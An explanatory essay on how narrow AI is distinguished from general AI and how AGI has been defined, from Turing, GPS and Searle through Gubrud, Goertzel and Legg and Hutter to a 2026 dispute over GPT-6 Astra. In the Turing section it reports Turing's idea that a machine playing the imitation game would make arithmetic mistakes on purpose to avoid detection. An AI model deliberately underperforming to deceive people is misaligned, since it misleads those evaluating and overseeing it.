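# Narrow AI, general AI and the dispute over what AGI means

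## What "narrow" and "general" mean, and two ways to tell them apart

AI researchers and developers commonly sort AI systems into narrow and general. Narrow AI does one task or a clearly bounded set of tasks, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that is competent across a wide range of tasks, usually judged against the range a human can do. There is no agreed rule for deciding which systems are narrow and which are general.

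The missing rule led to a public argument in September 2026. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared the same thing that weekend, Fortune (2026) reported. Brockman emphasized Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal unaided. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, measured the score at 99.9% in the most favorable setup, but its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* said the foundation was "not claiming that it is AGI". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here.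 Experts disagree* that he expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He also objected that the test covers only one of many parts of intelligence.

So the two sides drew opposite conclusions from the same results. Musser's short explanation, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, is that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, and by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

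### The basic terms

The closest thing to an official definition is in an international standard for AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). It defines narrow AI as a system "focused on defined tasks to address a specific problem" and general AI as one that "addresses a broad range of tasks with a satisfactory level of performance". Neither entry specifies how broad the range must be or what level of performance is satisfactory. According to a note under the second entry, people often use AGI in a stronger sense, for systems that can perform all the tasks a human can. A chat model that translates, drafts letters and writes passable code arguably counts as general AI under the standard's definition, but certainly not as AGI in the stronger sense.

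*Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes a practical symptom of narrowness. When a narrow system's context or goal changes slightly, a person typically has to reprogram or reconfigure it to restore its performance. For example, if the rule for moving the knight in chess changed, a human player could adapt without help, but a programmer would have to modify a conventional chess engine.

Much of the recent literature separates two measurements that people often conflate when they call a machine "smart". Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, call them performance and generality. Performance, or depth, is how well a system does a given task compared with people. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a set level of performance. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of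 criteria and benchmarks, still uses the same terms.

For anything above the lowest level, Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare a model's English prose with that of literate, fluent adults rather than with that of the whole population. Generality also depends on a set level of performance, so it shrinks when that level rises. A model that writes passable essays on any subject looks very broad if the standard is a passable essay, but the same model may cover only a few subjects if the standard is an essay as good as a professional's.

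Depth alone can't make a system general. Musser's example is the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. A calculator that handled more digits, faster, would be just as narrow. He describes the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text, and the basis of today's chat models) as barely articulate but general.

Superintelligence requires both measurements to be high. It is AI that far exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks; Morris and colleagues define it as doing a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. An AI can be general without being superintelligent, but the two are easily confused. Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence.

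The terms "human-level" and "human-like" are also easy to confuse. A human-level system performs as well as people do, while a human-like system works the way people do. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) point out in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* that the two are logically independent. A chess engine that searches millions of positions a second plays far above human level by a method no person could use. Conversely, a program that learned to read as a six-year-old does, mistakes included, would be human-like but well below the level of an adult.

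Even "human-level" means different things to different people, as *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, notes. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that the phrase cannot support a theoretical definition, since nobody has settled which humans, which tasks, or how much time and equipment each side gets. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) makes a similar point with a story in which a company announces a human-level AI. A visitor asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorize a phone number, and it can't do either. The makers reply that the machine is what they promised, because most people can't do these things either.

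### Two ways of drawing the line

One way to decide whether a system is general is to look at which tasks it does, how many, and how well, regardless of how it works inside. This is a functional definition. The other way is to start from an account of what general intelligence consists of and check whether the system has every part. This is a completeness requirement, and a system that lacks one part fails it, however good the other parts are.

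The phrases "functional depth" and "conceptual completeness" describe these two approaches, but neither is an established technical term. The first can mislead because depth, in the sense above, is performance on a task, and a functional definition of AGI must also include breadth. Otherwise, the calculator would count as AGI.

Morris and colleagues defend the functional approach by arguing that, although whether a machine can think is an interesting question, what it can do is much easier to measure and matters more for its effects on the world. They do not specify the list of tasks or the share of them that a system must pass, though they expect that share to be very high and probably below 100%.

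That openness explains part of the September quarrel, because people who all define AGI by function can still disagree. OpenAI's charter, as Information Age quotes it, defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Both definitions concern what a system does, but a system could do most paid work better than humans after an enormous amount of training and still learn slowly. It would then meet the charter's definition but not ARC Prize's.

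Completeness requirements come in two strengths, and they behave so differently that it is worth keeping them apart.

The milder kind is a list of testable abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list from a leading psychological theory of human mental abilities. The list has ten entries, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and the long-term storage of new information. Each counts for a tenth of the score, which is measured against a well-educated adult, and only 100% counts as AGI. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would score 90% and would not qualify. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, likewise proposes a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match.

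A list of this kind is functional too, since testers score it from the system's behavior, but strength in one ability cannot make up for the absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues want this because a system can sometimes complete a broad task by using an ability it has to cover for one it lacks. Testing each ability separately is supposed to expose the gap. Critics could reply that the gap may not matter if the workaround holds up on every task anyone cares about, and that a list drawn from human psychology could penalize a machine for being built differently. I find neither side's case complete without evidence about how often such workarounds fail in ordinary use.

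The stronger kind of completeness requirement concerns inner properties such as understanding or consciousness. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind and literally understands. People often misuse the phrase as a synonym for AGI. Morris and colleagues reject consciousness as a condition for AGI partly because scientists have no agreed method for detecting it in a machine. Subasioglu and Subasioglu, who reject performance-based definitions, concede that sentience and consciousness are hard to measure directly.

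Their own proposal falls between the two strengths. They name six components of what they call true intelligence, all of which concern a system's internal organization and none of which depends on whether the system has experiences. For five of the six, they offer criteria that an assessor could apply by examining the architecture, but they admit they have no independent measure of the last, interconnectedness. They look inside the system because, they argue, a definition confined to outward performance gives researchers no guidance about what to build. They also object that performance tests mix up the capacity to learn with what the system happened to meet in training, so a high or low score may show only whether the material was in the training data.

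### Four cases

A calculator, a chess program, a chat model and an average adult show where the approaches agree and where they part.

| | Functional definition | List of testable abilities | Inner properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Narrow, though superhuman at arithmetic | Fails nearly everything | No serious case for them |
| Chess program | Narrow, though superhuman at chess | Fails nearly everything | No serious case for them |
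| Chat model | General if the bar is low; disputed if it is high | Incomplete: 57% for GPT-5 | Disputed, with no agreed test |
| Average adult | General in ordinary speech; may miss a bar set by skilled people | Close, with some gaps | Present, by common assumption |

The calculator and the chess program are easy to classify. Morris and colleagues don't count calculator software as AI, and they class the chess engine Stockfish as superhuman and narrow. In Hendrycks and colleagues' list, arithmetic is one of five parts of mathematical ability, which makes up a tenth of the total, so even a perfect calculator would score only a few points.

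The verdicts differ for the chat model. Morris and colleagues rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as an "emerging" AGI, meaning that it did about as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better, over a wide range of tasks. By this rating, it was general but not yet good at most of what it did. By February 2026, some academics had concluded in a *Nature* commentary, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems already exist. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world.

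On the ability list, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Its total was 57%. These scores don't measure Astra, which came a year later, but they show how a model can do many tasks well and still fail a completeness requirement outright because it lacks one ability. If the requirement is consciousness, neither kind of score would help, because there is no test whose result both sides would accept.

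The average adult is the awkward case, since nearly everyone assumes that people are general. The level that Morris and colleagues call "competent" requires matching the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. An average adult may well do that when reading a newspaper or planning a trip, but has probably never learned to program or to read Portuguese, and on those tasks falls below almost everybody who has. Whether the adult passes depends on how many specialist tasks are on the list, and Morris and colleagues do not specify the list.

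The adult does better on the ability list, having a working long-term memory and being able to learn a new rule one day and apply it the next. But the standard is a *well-educated* adult. The sample questions include the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and the mathematics goes up to calculus. Many people would lose points, and a rule that reserves the word "general" for a score of 100% would exclude them if anyone applied it to humans. The adult meets only the requirement of inner properties without argument, because people credit one another with understanding and experience without a test.

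*Human ≠ AGI* argues that humans are not general intelligences. Morris and colleagues take the more common view that individual people are generally intelligent even though their abilities vary across tasks. Anyone who agrees with them must also accept that a machine can have some gaps and still be generally intelligent, and must then explain which gaps, and how many, would disqualify it.

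## 1950 to 2007: From Turing's test to the word AGI

People were arguing about behavior and inner make-up before the word AGI or a field called AI existed. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing began with the question "Can machines think?" He objected that answering it from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would amount to a Gallup poll, which he called absurd. Within a page, he replaced the question with one about behavior that he could state in fairly unambiguous words and that people could, in principle, test.

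### The imitation game

In Turing's game, a man and a woman answer typed questions from an interrogator in another room, who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, so he may lie about the length of his hair. The woman tries to help, and probably does best by telling the truth. Turing then supposes that a machine takes the man's part, and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper he makes the other player a man. Most people who have run the test since have ignored gender and asked judges to tell a human from a machine.

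Typing hides voices and looks, which Turing thought irrelevant. He did not want to penalize a machine for doing badly in beauty contests, or a man for losing a race against an airplane. The questions can cover almost any other subject. His sample questions include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, which the witness declines, a chess problem and a sum. The answer to the sum comes after half a minute and is off by 100. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he later says that a machine playing the game well would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because accuracy would give it away.

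The game tests breadth because the interrogator can change the subject. Turing's 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery" had described a restricted form in which the contestants only played chess. A narrow machine could pass that version, but it would fail the 1950 version as soon as the interrogator brought up another subject, such as the weather.

Turing described narrow machines without using the word "narrow". He wrote that people have seen thousands of machines, each built for "a very limited purpose" and useless for a slightly different one, and conclude that all machines must be like that. He disagreed because digital computers are universal. Given enough storage and speed, one computer can mimic any machine that moves between distinct states, provided that somebody writes a program for each case. This makes the hardware general, but it doesn't show that anyone can write a general program.

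Turing also raised the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and so lose the game. He called this objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did play well. A pass is therefore much stronger evidence than a failure. Some fifty years later, Pennachin and Goertzel made the same point in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, calling the test a sufficient but not a necessary criterion. They added that humans would fail the reverse test, since nobody can impersonate a pocket calculator without long delays.

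The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson raised the objection from inner make-up in a 1949 lecture, where he said that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing replied that, in its extreme form, this view leaves each of us unable to know that anybody else thinks, since the only way to be sure would be to be that person. People get around this difficulty with "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He imagined an oral examination in which a machine defends its sonnet line by line, answering questions such as why nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. He doubted that Jefferson would dismiss answers of that quality. Turing accepted that there is a mystery about consciousness but denied that anyone had to solve it before answering his question about machines.

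"Computing Machinery and Intelligence" is looser about rules than its reputation suggests. Turing's friend Robin Gandy, a logician, said that Turing intended it more as propaganda than as a contribution to philosophy, and remembered him reading passages aloud, sometimes with a giggle. The paper sets no pass mark, but in it Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes. Others later treated this prediction as a threshold. In 2014 the organizers of one contest announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed because it had fooled 33% of the judges, but many AI researchers were unimpressed.

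Better evidence came in 2025, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran the three-player version. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine for five minutes, then decided which was the person. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, was judged to be the person in 73% of its rounds, so the judges were right in only 27%, far below the 70% in Turing's forecast. Meta's Llama 3.1, with the same kind of instructions, was chosen in 56%. By any reading, the forecast had come true, about 25 years late. Turing had expected about a billion binary digits of storage to be enough, and Llama needs thousands of times that.

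A pass of this kind may not be good evidence of general intelligence. Without the instructions to play a character, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its rounds, though it had the same knowledge and reasoning ability. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's statements back into questions, won 23%, slightly more than GPT-4o, a far more capable model. The judges spent much of their five-minute conversations on small talk, which mainly measures how human-like a system seems. A longer examination by determined experts would be closer to what Turing's rules allow and would be a better test of the breadth of a system's abilities.

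### A program called general

The first well-known program with "general" in its name was the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in the late 1950s. They wanted to separate a method for solving problems from the facts of any particular problem. In their method, means-ends analysis, the program compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference, looks up an operation that reduces that kind of difference, and tries to apply it. If something prevents the operation, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal, and the program applies the same method to it.

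Newell and Simon illustrated this with a parent taking a child to nursery school. The difference between the present situation and the goal is distance, which a car reduces. But the car won't start because its battery is dead, so the parent needs a new one. A repair shop has batteries, and the parent needs a telephone to call the shop. GPS handled the Tower of Hanoi puzzle the same way. To move the largest disk to its final peg, the program first had to clear away the smaller disks. That required moving the second largest, which in turn required clearing the disks above it, and so on.

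By 1969 George Ernst and Newell had run GPS on eleven kinds of task, a wide range for one program of that era, including symbolic integration, river-crossing puzzles and completing a series of letters. But a person had to prepare every task by hand, describing the objects and the permitted operations, listing the differences that mattered, ranking them by difficulty and specifying which operation reduced which difference. Much of the intelligence in solving an unfamiliar problem goes into that preparation. Pennachin and Goertzel deny that the puzzles were general problems, because GPS learned nothing from solving them, and they think its rigidity limited the kinds of problem it could handle. They grant that a mind probably needs something like its basic procedure to plan.

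So the General Problem Solver (GPS) had a general method but lacked general competence. Turing's universal computer similarly falls short of a program that can talk about anything. Each time the task changes, a person has to supply what GPS or the universal computer lacks.

In their 1976 Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon claimed that a "physical symbol system", roughly a machine that builds, stores and alters structures made of symbols, has the necessary and sufficient means for "general intelligent action". They used this phrase to mean "the same scope of intelligence as we see in human action", with behavior that suits the system's ends and adapts to its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity. This is an early functional definition of general intelligence, and it measures breadth by human scope. Their claim about what such a system must contain is a separate hypothesis,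 which evidence could refute without undermining the definition. Several later definitions separate the two less cleanly.

### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle thought that a program's behavior, however suitable, could not settle whether it understood anything. His *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) disputed some researchers' conclusion that programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale understood the short stories they answered questions about. Given a story in which a man in a restaurant is served a burned hamburger and storms out without paying, such a program could answer that he hadn't eaten it, although that isn't stated in the story.

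Searle imagined himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese writing, and he has a rule book in English that lets him match the symbols by their shapes and pass other symbols back. Unknown to him, the sheets contain stories and questions about them, and his replies are answers. Suppose that the rules are so good, and he becomes so quick at following them, that his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word. But he has done everything that a computer running the program would do. A computer, then, doesn't understand Chinese merely because it runs that program. Searle later condensed the reasoning into three premises and a conclusion:

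1. Programs are purely formal: they specify operations on symbols by shape alone.
2. Minds have contents: a thought is about something.
3. Manipulating symbols by shape is not enough to give them content.
4. Therefore running a program is not enough to have a mind.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise, which the thought experiment supports. According to what Searle called the systems reply, the man in the room is only one part of a system, like a computer's central processor, and understanding belongs to the whole system, including the rule book, the paper and the stored symbols. Searle answered that the man could memorize everything, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle added that if taking in and giving out information by rule were enough for a mind, the stomach could be said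 to have one.

This answer is weaker than it looks, because defenders of the systems reply can say that the man now carries out two sets of processes, and that his ignorance of Chinese shows only that the English-speaking one lacks access to the other. Searle anticipated a similar objection and wrote that the English-speaking part knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the other part knows only which squiggle follows which. But that restates his conclusion and gives someone who doubted it no new reason to accept it. Nobody has shown how following the rules would produce understanding, though, so the systems reply blocks Searle's argument without establishing that the system understands anything.

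Turing's polite convention doesn't answer Searle's argument either. When critics pointed out that we judge other people's understanding by their behavior, Searle replied that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He thought machines could think, because he considered brains to be machines that do, but he denied that a program alone could account for thinking.

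Searle used "strong AI" for the thesis he attacked, that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. He used "weak AI" for the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, for instance by making psychologists' hypotheses exact enough to test, and he did not object to that view. Neither term describes how many tasks a system can do. Schank's programs were extremely narrow, yet the claims people made for them were strong AI in Searle's sense. Conversely, a simulation of all human thinking would be as broad as a person, but a researcher could still treat it purely as a model, consistent with weak AI.

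Searle stipulates that the Chinese room gives the right answers, so its lack of understanding can't count against it under a functional definition of general intelligence. His argument counts against a claim to AGI only if AGI requires understanding, and the two camps disagree about whether it does.

### Bounded applications and the AI effect

The early researchers had promised that machines with general intelligence would arrive soon. Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, said in 1970 that the coming machine would be able to read Shakespeare, maintain a car, tell jokes, play office politics and have a fight, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

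Programs that worked on toy problems then failed on larger ones. A computer can search through the possible moves in a puzzle with a few blocks or disks, but their number multiplies with every added object and step. The mathematician James Lighthill emphasized this "combinatorial explosion" in a critical review of AI for the British government's research council in 1973, and funding in Britain fell sharply. American funders also began to ask for useful applications. A practical way for researchers to provide them was to limit each program to a narrower range of problems.

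Expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s stored specialists' knowledge of one field as rules. MYCIN, a program from Stanford, recommended antibiotics for bacterial infections and did well in comparisons with doctors. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote in 1984 that when someone gave MYCIN a case of cholera, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. This would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would perhaps have died of the disease long before then. MYCIN was useful for the cases its rules covered, but it could not detect when a case fell outside them.

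Some large projects still aimed at generality. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in the early 1980s, included casual conversation among its ten-year goals and did not reach them. Doug Lenat started Cyc in the mid-1980s to write down all of common sense in formal logic. The encoding took enormous effort, and Pennachin and Goertzel judge that the project soon drifted from its original aim. After the market for expert systems collapsed late in the decade, researchers had further reason to prefer modest problems with measurable results, such as recognizing speech. Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson, who work on general intelligence, complain that AI and cognitive science both all but abandoned their core subject for a more limited version of it. In a 2000 interview, quoted at the start of the preface to Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial general intelligence* (2007), Minsky complained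 that the field had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains".

Specialized AI also got little credit. People tend to stop regarding a task as a mark of intelligence once a machine can do it, a pattern known as the AI effect. Reading printed text and recognizing speech were once central problems of AI, but people came to see them as ordinary software after they became reliable. The historian Pamela McCorduck called this an odd paradox, since it leaves AI researchers with only the problems they haven't solved. A popular version, known as Tesler's theorem, is that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Turing had noticed the tendency in 1950, when he wrote that if you describe how a machine might do something that supposedly no machine can do, people think the method "really rather base".

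One explanation, from the computer scientist Michael Kearns, is that people may be trying to preserve a special role for humans. But some of this reclassifying is reasonable. Before the 1990s it was sensible to suppose that a machine would need considerable general intelligence to beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that did it in 1997, examined some 200 million positions a second and had no ability outside chess. Its play was superhuman, but it showed that chess skill is poor evidence of any other skill. Pennachin and Goertzel explain why with a definition of intelligence from a treatise on robotics, "the ability to behave appropriately under unpredictable conditions". A chessboard is very predictable compared with our surroundings.

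The AI effect is therefore a fair complaint against people who announce a criterion for general intelligence and withdraw it when a machine meets it. It is a much weaker complaint against people who treated the task only as a sign of something broader and later learned that it was a poor one. Both kinds of critic reappeared in 2026, when developers complained that the bar for AGI had moved.

### The words "AGI" and "narrow AI"

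By the 1990s the people who still wanted to build a general machine needed a name for it, since "AI" had come to cover spam filters and chess engines. The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about war. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, presented it as a poster at a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. He feared that self-replicating factories and automated armies would make rivals race to build up weapons and strike first. He argued that people had always slowed such races down because they get tired, make mistakes and resist "being herded into senseless wars", and that until then there had been no "general replacement for the human brain".

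That setting explains his definition. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as AI that equals or beats the human brain "in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. His examples were running a mine or factory, flying an airplane, analyzing intelligence data and planning a battle. Such systems need not be conscious or copy the brain's design. He expected real ones to be only roughly like people, and thought that a machine matching human intelligence would probably surpass it, because a machine doesn't tire and can be copied without twenty years of schooling.

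Hardly anyone picked up the phrase. It came up again a few years later, when Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI. Their working title was "Real AI". In MIRI's 2013 interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, Goertzel said he had known this was too edgy, since narrow AI is real AI too. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel thought it lacked pizazz but was the best suggestion.

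Accounts differ on the details. *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (Goertzel, 2011) dates Legg's suggestion to "2002 or so", and elsewhere Goertzel has said 2001 or 2002. Peter Voss, another contributor to the book, told an Intel podcast that he, Goertzel and Legg settled on the title together. Goertzel was in touch with Voss at the time, so the two accounts may describe the same exchange. Goertzel remembers the book appearing in 2005, but the publisher's record for Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* dates the hardcover to November 30, 2006, with a copyright of 2007. Nobody disputes that Gubrud used the term first, or that Goertzel, who learned of Gubrud's paper only later, did the most to spread the term.

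"Strong AI" was the obvious alternative. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used it for AI at or beyond the human level. He contrasted it with "narrow AI", meaning systems that perform a specific useful function that once required human intelligence, and do so at least as well as people. Goertzel disliked the pairing because the natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", which seemed to him an insult to the builders of existing systems. Deep Blue, for example, was a strong chess player. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" in Searle's sense.

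Goertzel describes Searle's strong AI slightly inaccurately, as the hypothesis that if a system behaves as if it has a mind, we should assume it has one. That is closer to Turing's polite convention. Searle's thesis was about whether the right program is enough to make a mind.

Kurzweil helped to merge two distinctions by treating "strong" as the opposite of "narrow". This made "weak" and "narrow" seem like synonyms, and many writers have since used them that way, even though Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* has at times carried a warning against the confusion.

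Kurzweil and Goertzel also disagreed about how general AI would be developed. Kurzweil expected narrow AI to become steadily less narrow as engineers combined methods and learned more about the brain. Pennachin and Goertzel thought that solving narrow problems in isolation helps less than most researchers believed, because the best way to build one part of a mind by itself is often very different from the best way to build it as part of a complete mind.

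Their opening chapter defines narrow AI as programs that show intelligence "in one or another specialized area", such as medical diagnosis or driving. An AGI is a program that can handle many kinds of complex problem in "a variety of different domains", runs itself, and has "its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". Like Gubrud's, this definition combines what a system does with its inner make-up, but in a different way.

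| Definition | Clause | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Gubrud | Rivals or surpasses the brain in complexity | Inner make-up |
| Gubrud | Rivals or surpasses the brain in speed | Either: the hardware's speed, or how fast it finishes tasks |
| Gubrud | Acquires general knowledge and reasons with it | Mainly function |
| Gubrud | Usable wherever industry or the military would need a human intelligence | Function |
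| Pennachin and Goertzel | Solves varied complex problems in varied domains | Function |
| Pennachin and Goertzel | Controls itself autonomously | Mainly function, since observers can see whether it needs an operator |
| Pennachin and Goertzel | Has its own thoughts, worries and feelings | Inner make-up |
| Pennachin and Goertzel | Has its own strengths, weaknesses and predispositions | Either: behavior would reveal them |

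If a system could run the mine and plan the battle but felt nothing, Gubrud would call it an AGI, while Pennachin and Goertzel, on a literal reading of their definition, would not. The definitions also differ on autonomy. A program that answers questions in every field but does nothing until somebody asks would probably not meet Pennachin and Goertzel's definition, though Gubrud's commander might prefer it. The weak spot in Gubrud's definition is its opening clause on complexity, which would exclude a machine much simpler than a brain even if it could replace people everywhere. However, he goes on to write that replacing human brains in such tasks is "what matters", which suggests that he would have counted the machine as an AGI.

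Pennachin and Goertzel may not have intended the worries and feelings as a strict condition. Later in the same chapter they write that intelligence "is about what, not how", and approve of definitions that specify nothing about a system's internals. They add that certain inner structures might turn out to be necessary for behaving intelligently enough, but that neither psychology nor AI was close to being able to tell. If so, the feelings are a guess about what a general system will be like, and the definition is still usable without them.

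Neither definition has a clear threshold for breadth. Gubrud tied his to jobs that people were doing, so one could in principle check a system against the work of a factory or a general staff, but "a variety of different domains" could mean a handful or thousands. Goertzel conceded in 2011 that "general" is a problematic word, because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than others. The chapter makes the same point about people, whose intelligence "is not all that general" because so much of it is specialized for seeing, moving and dealing with one another. The editors asked only that each of the book's contributors be clear about the concept of intelligence behind the work, and didn't try to impose a common definition. Legg was by then working with Marcus Hutter, another contributor, on a definition written as an equation.

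## 2007 to 2019: Two formal definitions of general intelligence

Legg and Hutter needed a definition of intelligence in ordinary language that they could turn into an equation. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), they looked for one in 71 existing definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Some are long lists of abilities, while others are a single phrase, such as the psychologist Herbert Woodrow's "the capacity to acquire capacity". Edwin Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure.

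Legg and Hutter combined three recurring features of intelligence: it belongs to an agent interacting with its surroundings, it involves success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts when the goal or surroundings change. In their definition, intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They deliberately left out learning, reasoning and understanding. They thought the definition already covered these abilities, because an agent without them would fail in many environments. This let them avoid assuming that every intelligent agent needs the same set of abilities, which is where a completeness requirement would start.

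*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) summarized the same list differently, reducing it to ten separate criteria so that researchers could tick the ones they meant by "intelligence".

The definitions on the list differ on whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, a disagreement that became important later. The adult can do far more now, but the child may learn new things faster. Legg and Hutter saw that definitions like Woodrow's favor the child, and they agreed that solving a hard problem on the spot can depend more on experience than on intelligence. How much their own formula reflects this is a separate question.

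### The universal intelligence formula

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) takes its setup from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. At each step, an agent chooses an action, and its environment returns an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. The agent can be anything that chooses actions, including a person pushing buttons.

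Their example is a game with two coins. In each round the player guesses whether the toss will produce zero, one or two heads, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one every time. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after some rounds and change the guess. Nobody has to explain the goal, because the player learns it from the rewards, much as a dog learns from treats.

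The definition must also weigh early rewards against late ones. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 a round from the start, while another explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 and then earns 1.0 a round. After 100 rounds the explorer trails 36 to 90, but after 1,000 it is ahead. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a cutoff by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so each environment has its own balance of early and late rewards.

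The full formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum runs over every computable environment, meaning every one for which a program could calculate the probabilities of what happens next. Such an environment can contain chance, as the coin game does. The total, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

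The term 2^(−K(μ)) weights each environment, because there are infinitely many and they can't all count equally. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves its weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits than another counts about a thousandth as much.

Legg and Hutter justify the preference for simplicity with Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is most likely to be correct. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but a fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the next. The correct answer on IQ tests is 10, which suggests to Legg and Hutter that people already consider it intelligent to use Occam's razor. Under their weights, an agent that expects simple patterns does well on average.

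To see how the sum works, suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, with K equal to 1, 2 and 3 respectively. A specialist gets the full reward in A and nothing in B or C, while a generalist gets 0.6 in each.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.5 | 0.525 |

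The generalist scores slightly higher, although it never gets a full reward. The specialist comes close only because the one environment it mastered is the simplest. If it had mastered C instead, it would have scored 0.125.

Deep Blue is more like a specialist in C, since the rules of chess take many bits to describe. Legg and Hutter conclude that its universal intelligence is very low, below that of a crude learner that records, for each observation, which actions have brought reward and usually repeats the best one. That learner would be hopeless at chess but could exploit simple regularities almost anywhere. A version that also remembers its previous action ranks higher still, because it can handle, for example, a game that rewards the player only for doing something different from last time.

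AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, is at the top of the scale. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience so far and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. Legg and Hutter were less sure where people would rank, because human brains are specialized for information from human senses and might not score especially high compared with some learning algorithms.

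They call their approach "unabashedly functional". They reply to Searle's Chinese room argument that understanding is relevant to what they want to measure only if it affects how well an agent performs in some environment, and their formula already counts any such effect.

### Objections to the formula

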